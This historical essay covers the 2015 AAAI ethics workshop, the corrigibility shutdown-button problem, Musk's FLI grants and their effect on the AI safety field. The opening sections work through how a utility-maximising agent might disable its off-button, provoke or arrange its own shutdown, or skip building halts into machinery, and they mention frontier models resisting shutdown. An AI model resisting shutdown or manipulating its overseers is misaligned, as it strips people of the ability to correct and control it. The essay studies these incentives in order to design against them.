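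Soares and colleagues studied shutdown as the simplest case of being corrigible, or open to correction. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers press a button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent's utility function should meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
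4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it does its normal task as well as it can.

An example with invented numbers shows why conditions 2 and 3 are hard to meet together. Suppose that the task is worth 10 to the agent, that shutting down on command is worth 1, and that the programmers will press the button with probability one half. If the agent leaves the button alone, it can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5. Disabling the button would reduce the task's value to 9, but the agent would get that for certain, so it disables the button. If the programmers raise the value of shutdown to 20, the agent gains by having the button pressed, and it might do something harmful on purpose to frighten them into pressing it. A value of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change, for example if it wins the lottery and has more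 to lose from a shutdown.

The programmers therefore need a payment that adjusts itself. Armstrong had suggested one in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), where he imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves, and asked what would happen if the AI did not care whether the explosives went off. Soares and colleagues wrote a version of it as

*U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = *U*ₙ(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) if there is no press,

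*U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = *U*ₛ(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) + *f*(*a*₁) if there is a press.

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the agent's two actions, and *o* is what it observes in between, including whether the programmers pressed the button. *U*ₙ scores the normal task and *U*ₛ scores shutting down properly. The payment is

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*₁],

where E means the average the agent expects after taking action *a*₁. In the example the payment is 10 − 1 = 9. A press is now worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as no press. If the agent leaves the button alone it gets 10 either way, and if it spends 1 on disabling the button it gets 9. It has no reason to pay for interference, and it still shuts down on command, because the payment doesn't depend on what it does after the press.

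But an agent that is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button is also indifferent to whether the button works. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines halt on command would reduce the value of its task by 0.1. If the agent includes the halt, the task is worth 9.9, a shutdown is worth 1 and the payment is 8.9, so the total is 9.9 with or without a press. If it leaves the halt out, the task is worth 10 and a shutdown is worth, say, −1,000, because the machines keep running after the press. The payment then rises to 1,010 and the total is 10 either way, so the agent leaves the halt out. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do so however small the gain and however bad the shutdown, which breaks condition 4.

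They used a coin toss to show a second flaw. The agent gets 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so its expected score is 5 if it just watches. Suppose it builds a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the payment raises the score after a press to 10 as well. By this calculation the arm doubles the agent's expected score, although it has no effect on the coin. Such an agent would arrange its own shutdown after any bad luck, which breaks condition 3.

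Soares and colleagues thought a better way to reason about what would have happened otherwise might repair the second flaw, but the first looked harder. Read strictly, Condition 5 requires the agent to act like a machine that pursues only its task until someone presses the button, and such a machine would put no resources into keeping its shutdown working. They concluded that "a corrigible solution to the shutdown problem does not yet exist", and that a solution might have to give up utility maximisation. They used the button as a simple model for studying the incentives and did not expect anyone to fit one to real machines.

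Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025 and 2026, and some had reformulated it. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) reduced it to three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to convert any goal into one that meets four of the original five conditions, with an extension for the troublesome condition 4.

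Others dropped condition 3. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, and Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposed giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that an AI able to escape control would switch itself off. The 2015 paper had warned about a similar agent, one that does harm in order to be stopped. Goldstein and Robinson replied that the danger is not so serious, and that an AI with access to its own off-button would press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also drops condition 3, because people may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Eleven years after the workshop, researchers did not fully agree on what a solution has to do.

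By 2026, researchers could also study resistance to shutdown in real systems. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on building shutdown tests, cites both the workshop paper and a study by Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues in which frontier language models resisted shutdown.

### A separate layer or a single utility function

A design question connected the two groups at the workshop. After Dennis's talk, participants discussed at length whether a separate ethical layer on top of a robot's ordinary planning could work in more complex situations. Many preferred a system that combines ethical reasoning with every other kind by giving each option a single score and taking the highest. Dennis granted that this suited learning methods such as the Andersons', but she warned that if a trainer sometimes forces the system to take an option it scores low, the system may learn to avoid the trainer. She noted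 that other researchers at the workshop were investigating this problem, and cited *Corrigibility*.

Each group's paper shows a weakness in the other's design. Someone can inspect a separate layer and prove things about it, as Dennis and colleagues did, whereas a single score mixes the ethics with everything else, which makes it harder to examine. But Soares and colleagues distrusted restraints on a system that already has a reason to get round them. If programmers add penalties for deception, they wrote, the agent has an incentive to look for ways of misleading people that the penalties don't cover. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to mislead people, and they compared adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element.

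Whether the objection applies to the filter depends on how capable the rest of the system is. The robot on the grid chooses among moves the filter has approved, and nothing in it searches for moves whose harm the simulation would miss. A planner that could model its own filter might search for them. The machine ethicists were building for care homes and small robots, where a filter is a sensible choice. The MIRI group was thinking about machines that did not exist, so the two groups could disagree about the right design and still agree about the machines of 2015.

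Dennis also reported that people agreed with her that it isn't enough for a system to behave ethically unless others can know that it does. Soares and colleagues made a similar point at the end of their paper, where they wanted a formal basis for confidence that a system will cooperate with its programmers.

### Dates, people and citations

The workshop did not come out of the Puerto Rico conference or the open letter. AAAI asked for workshop proposals on 2 May 2014, in *Workshops at the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Wong, 2014), with a deadline of 1 June and decisions by 1 July. The chairs particularly encouraged interdisciplinary proposals, so a workshop on ethics did not need outside prompting. Tegmark's paper is dated 4 September. On 18 October, MIRI's *New paper* announced *Corrigibility* and its acceptance by the workshop. AAAI wanted final versions of all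 workshop papers by 25 November, so the papers were finished more than a month before the conference in San Juan.

Four of the workshop's five papers on long-term safety had an author at the Puerto Rico conference. The caption to the conference photograph on the Future of Life Institute's website names Armstrong, Hibbard, Soares, Yudkowsky and Tegmark, but no author of the other nine papers. A few people from machine ethics did attend, such as Wendell Wallach, whose work on ethical standards for machines the priorities document cites.

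The 23 January version of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, completed two days before the workshop, cites three of the workshop's papers, all on long-term safety. It uses the term "corrigible", from Soares and colleagues, and suggests that researchers could design utility functions or decision processes so that a system doesn't try to avoid shutdown. It cites Hibbard on theoretical frameworks for such systems, and Tegmark on whether learned concepts will carry over to radically new situations. Because this version predates the workshop, it drew on the papers and not on the discussion in Austin.

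Tegmark was one of the three drafters, and Hibbard was among those they thanked for feedback, so the citations don't show that the papers had impressed strangers either. The drafters also drew on the MIRI group's ideas by citing several of the institute's own technical reports. Muehlhauser (2015), MIRI's director, told its supporters with evident satisfaction in *February 2015 Newsletter* that the letter cited its papers, although the citations are in the attached document. He had given the drafters feedback too. A small circle of people concerned with long-term safety was active in both places, which is the main connection between them.

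The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not appear to have helped organise the workshop. Its *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), a page about the following year's meeting, calls the Austin workshop successful but does not say that FLI had any part in it. By contrast, Conn (2016) wrote in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* that FLI was honoured to have been a part of the 2016 meeting.

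## Musk's $10 million, the research it paid for and the effect on the field

On 15 January 2015 FLI announced that Elon Musk was giving it $10 million for a worldwide research programme. In *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Siegel (2015) quotes Musk as saying he did so because he agreed with the leading AI researchers who had signed the open letter to say that safety was important. Musk had been warning about AI in public since the previous August, so the letter can't be the whole explanation. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

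### From the pledge to 37 projects

FLI soon opened a competition for the first $6 million. It ruled out work that aimed simply to make AI more capable, and gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if it became far more capable than the systems of the day. Work on near-term problems also got priority if it was likely to be a first step towards that goal. Nearly 300 applicants asked for $105 million in total.

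Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, followed the competition closely and decided that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) also reports that Musk's donation required FLI to pay out $2 million in each of three years. If $300,000 of the first year's money went to one-year projects, the other projects would need only $1.7 million in each of the next two years, leaving $600,000 unspent. Open Philanthropy persuaded many applicants to spread short projects over a longer period, and added $1,186,000 of its own.

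On 1 July Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million over three years. These five grants give an idea of the range:

| Recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre on AI policy, shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Machines that learn what people value | $342,727 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests | $250,000 |
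| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Systems that notice unfamiliar situations and act cautiously | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control over autonomous weapons | $136,918 |

Some of this money paid researchers to continue work from the Austin workshop. In the summary printed in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Fallenstein's group promised to improve its models of corrigible agents, the subject of its workshop paper. Kaj Sotala received $20,000 to continue studying how AI systems could learn human-like concepts.

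A good deal of the money also went to people who were already involved. At least eight of the 37 grants, together worth about $2.9 million, went to researchers who had been at the Puerto Rico conference. After Bostrom's centre, the two largest grants went to Russell and Francesca Rossi, who both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. An expert panel chose the winners, and Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the final meeting, thought the panel had decided consistently on quality. Some overlap was hard to avoid in such a small field, but it means the money brought in fewer new people than the number of grants suggests. Other recipients came from well outside long-term safety, such as Manuela Veloso, a former president of AAAI, who received $200,000 for work on AI systems that explain their decisions.

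The rest of the pledge is harder to trace. In July 2015 FLI planned to spend a remaining $4 million on the areas that proved most promising. Three years later, Conn (2018) announced ten more grants in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* and wrote that both rounds came from the original $10 million. The new grants were specifically for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of tasks people can. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams applied and asked for $47 million.

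FLI put the first-round total at $7.1 million in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) and at $6.5 million on its later page about the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, while the individual grants in the annual report add up to $6.7 million. Whichever figure is right, Musk's share of the first round was at most $6 million, so the two rounds account for no more than about $8 million of his pledge. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) mentions a later $4 million from the Musk Foundation to FLI, but it is unclear whether any of that was part of the 2015 pledge.

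### How the co-funder judged the results

Open Philanthropy, which had put money into the programme, reviewed it in 2015 and again in 2017. FLI's staff read both reviews before publication. The second review relies heavily on the opinions of Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. The reviewers were nevertheless fairly frank about what had gone wrong.

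In 2015 the reviewers were pleased with the overall quality of the applications, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected from FLI's estimate. FLI had also told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. This pushed budgets down, and the reviewers suspected it was one reason some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew.

They thought the withdrawals might in turn explain why a programme meant to prepare for much more capable AI funded little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the field's recent progress. Only one of the 37 titles refers to deep networks. It belongs to Fuxin Li's $121,642 project on predicting when an image-recognition network is about to make a mistake.

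The projects had been running for eighteen months when Open Philanthropy reviewed them in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, including some that grantees only attended. The reviewers were surprised at how cheap many of the projects were. The average budget was around $60,000 a year, less than they would expect one graduate student to cost. They judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more looked promising to them and would probably not have happened without the competition. They thought many of the others, including several on policy and several by people already committed to the subject, might well have gone ahead anyway.

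They had also become more worried that some researchers were relabelling their existing work as AI safety without changing it. They named no one, and this is hard to judge from outside. For example, the publication list in the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) includes a paper on model counting, which means estimating how many solutions a logical formula has. According to FLI's note, tighter limits on the error could make an AI system's reasoning about probabilities more robust. The connection is reasonable, and the priorities document did ask for better guarantees, but a specialist in model counting might have written the same paper without the grant.

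### Signs of a change in the field

FLI has repeatedly said that it helped make AI safety mainstream. This claim is easier to test if "mainstream" means that researchers present safety work at ordinary AI conferences, public agencies fund it, and AI researchers in general think it matters.

The conferences provide the most direct evidence of the grants' effect on the field. AAAI held a second workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. Conn reports that eleven FLI grantees, including Rossi, Veloso, Li and Nate Soares of MIRI, gave all the technical talks in the afternoon. In the morning, Toby Walsh gave a talk on why an intelligence explosion might never happen.

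Walsh argued that people know far more than they used to but learn no faster. A new language is as hard to learn as ever, so he saw no reason to expect machines to do better at improving themselves. Even if they did improve, the gains might shrink. If each generation of machines gained half as much as the previous one, the total gain would be 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., which never exceeds 2. Several people in the audience objected. Tegmark pointed out that Walsh was saying an intelligence explosion might not happen and the audience was saying it might, and that both could be right. Even if the gains halved each time, their limit could be far above human ability, and Walsh expected superintelligent machines of some kind.

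Grantees also published in the main programmes of leading conferences. At NIPS, one of the two largest machine-learning meetings, Russell and three colleagues presented "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in 2016. In their model, a person and a robot share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what these are, so the robot has a reason to watch and learn. Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, a leading AI company, took up the problem of the Austin paper on shutdown. They presented a method that lets a learning system disregard past interruptions by people, so that these don't affect what it decides to do. FLI also co-organised a workshop on reliable machine learning at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which Jacob Steinhardt ran with support from the grant programme.

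The money links these papers and talks to January 2015, but that doesn't show they wouldn't have existed without it. Russell was already proposing that machines learn people's preferences when he spoke in Puerto Rico, and Armstrong had been writing about indifference to shutdown since 2010. Forty-three papers in eighteen months is also few compared with the 539 in the main programme of the 2015 AAAI conference alone. FLI has overstated the effect at least once, when its report for 2015 presented the Austin workshop as a result of the Puerto Rico conference, the open letters and the grants, although AAAI had invited workshop proposals in May 2014.

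In one fairly clear case, the open letter had some influence within eight months on the research a government agency offered to fund. On 28 August 2015 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research in the United States, published a *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) inviting proposals on systems that monitor and assess themselves. According to Open Philanthropy, an NSF programme director had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for wording similar to that of FLI's competition. The influence was limited, because NSF offered the support through an existing programme, and a system that checks its own performance is useful whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. NSF also began its letter by citing an explosion of interest in intelligent systems, which would have given it a reason to act anyway.

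The evidence is weaker in other cases. Open Philanthropy thought that an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, might be related to the publicity around the competition, but had no specific evidence. NSF asked in *Smart and Autonomous Systems* for machines that recognise their own limits and take account of ethical norms. The priorities document had similar aims, but so did many roboticists, and there is no documented connection.

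By 2023 NSF had a programme devoted to safety, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, which it justified by pointing to the rapid growth of AI systems in size and ability. NSF ran the programme and shared its cost with Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, the same philanthropists who had added to Musk's money in 2015. NSF has since archived the call for proposals.

AI Impacts, which had received $49,310 in FLI's first round of grants, surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2016, about half of them thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. In the two later surveys, about 70% did. But in all three, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The surveys do not show why researchers held these views.

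There is no comparable survey from before January 2015, so the 2016 figures cannot show whether the conference and the letter had changed anyone's mind. The clearest rise came between 2016 and 2022, well after the January events and while AI systems were improving quickly. It also came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the popularity of chatbots does not explain it.

### Other explanations

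Progress in deep learning is the strongest rival explanation. It would have made powerful AI seem closer whatever FLI did, and Bart Selman said in Puerto Rico that it was the main reason his colleagues were already changing their minds. The publicity of 2014, including Bostrom's book and the warnings from Musk and Hawking, also preceded the January events and may have brought some people to the conference. But neither explains results such as the NSF letter or the grants to Li and Veloso, where FLI's role is documented. It seems likely that deep learning and the publicity made researchers more receptive, and that the January events gave some of them money and a respectable way to work on the subject.

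The FLI conference may also have mattered less to Musk than other events that year. In December 2015 he helped to found OpenAI, which has influenced AI far more than any grant programme. He described its origins to a California court in April 2026, when he was suing the company for abandoning its non-profit mission. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his account of a 2015 meeting with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. According to Musk, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and, when Musk worried about the risks, called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because of this insult.

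If that is true, one of the largest consequences of concern about AI came from a private quarrel and fear of Google, not from the open letter. Musk gave OpenAI at least $38 million, nearly four times his pledge to FLI. But he described the conversation years later, while suing for more than $150 billion in damages, and he had good reason to present himself as someone who cared about safety. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a struggle for control of the company and resented its success. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, the lawyer also suggested that Musk worried more whenever somebody else was in charge. Even on Musk's own account, he was already worried when he met Page, so the quarrel better explains his decision to start a laboratory than his concern about AI.

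### The complaint about priorities

Some critics thought the money and attention were going to the wrong problems. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in The New York Times that anxiety about superintelligence distracted from the discrimination already present in machine-learning systems. Andrew Ng and Walsh had earlier said that it distracted from AI's effect on jobs.

The list of grants partly supports this complaint. Four of the 37 projects were about autonomous weapons, legal liability or the effect of AI on work. Together they received about $400,000, or 6% of the total, while Bostrom's centre received 22%. None of the project titles mentions discrimination. CSER had said that a minority of the money would go to economics, law, ethics and policy, and most of that share went to an institute known for its work on the distant future.

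The complaint is weaker for the technical projects, which were the majority. Li showed the Phoenix workshop how changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a recognition system misidentify it, and Benjamin Rubinstein showed how slight changes to a face can make a system confuse two people. These were faults in existing software. David Parkes of Harvard used part of his $200,000 for work on protecting personal data. FLI also campaigned on a present danger in July 2015, when it worked with Russell and Walsh on an open letter against autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter by the end of the year.

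The grants also probably did not take money away from research on discrimination, since Musk gave the money specifically for keeping future AI beneficial. The critics' argument about attention is stronger, because newspapers and officials can follow only a few issues at a time, and Musk's name drew them towards superintelligence even when researchers such as Selman were trying to interest them in something else.

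### Long-term concerns by 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not think the long-term question had been settled in 2015. In its *2017 Annual Report* (2018), Tegmark wrote that near-term safety research was now established but that AGI was still the most controversial topic. He described the 2015 letter as worded "in vague terms". By contrast, the principles from FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar explicitly mention superintelligence and existential risk, and more than 1,200 AI researchers had signed them.

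By 2026, much of what had seemed speculative in Puerto Rico had become ordinary work. Researchers now run shutdown tests on frontier language models. Vincent Conitzer, who wrote one of the recent shutdown proposals, received $200,000 in FLI's first grant round to build ethics into AI. Leading companies publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities, limits and safety test results, and Musk's own AI company has an equivalent. At the trial in April, OpenAI's lawyer spent hours attacking Musk's motives but did not dispute that AGI could be dangerous.
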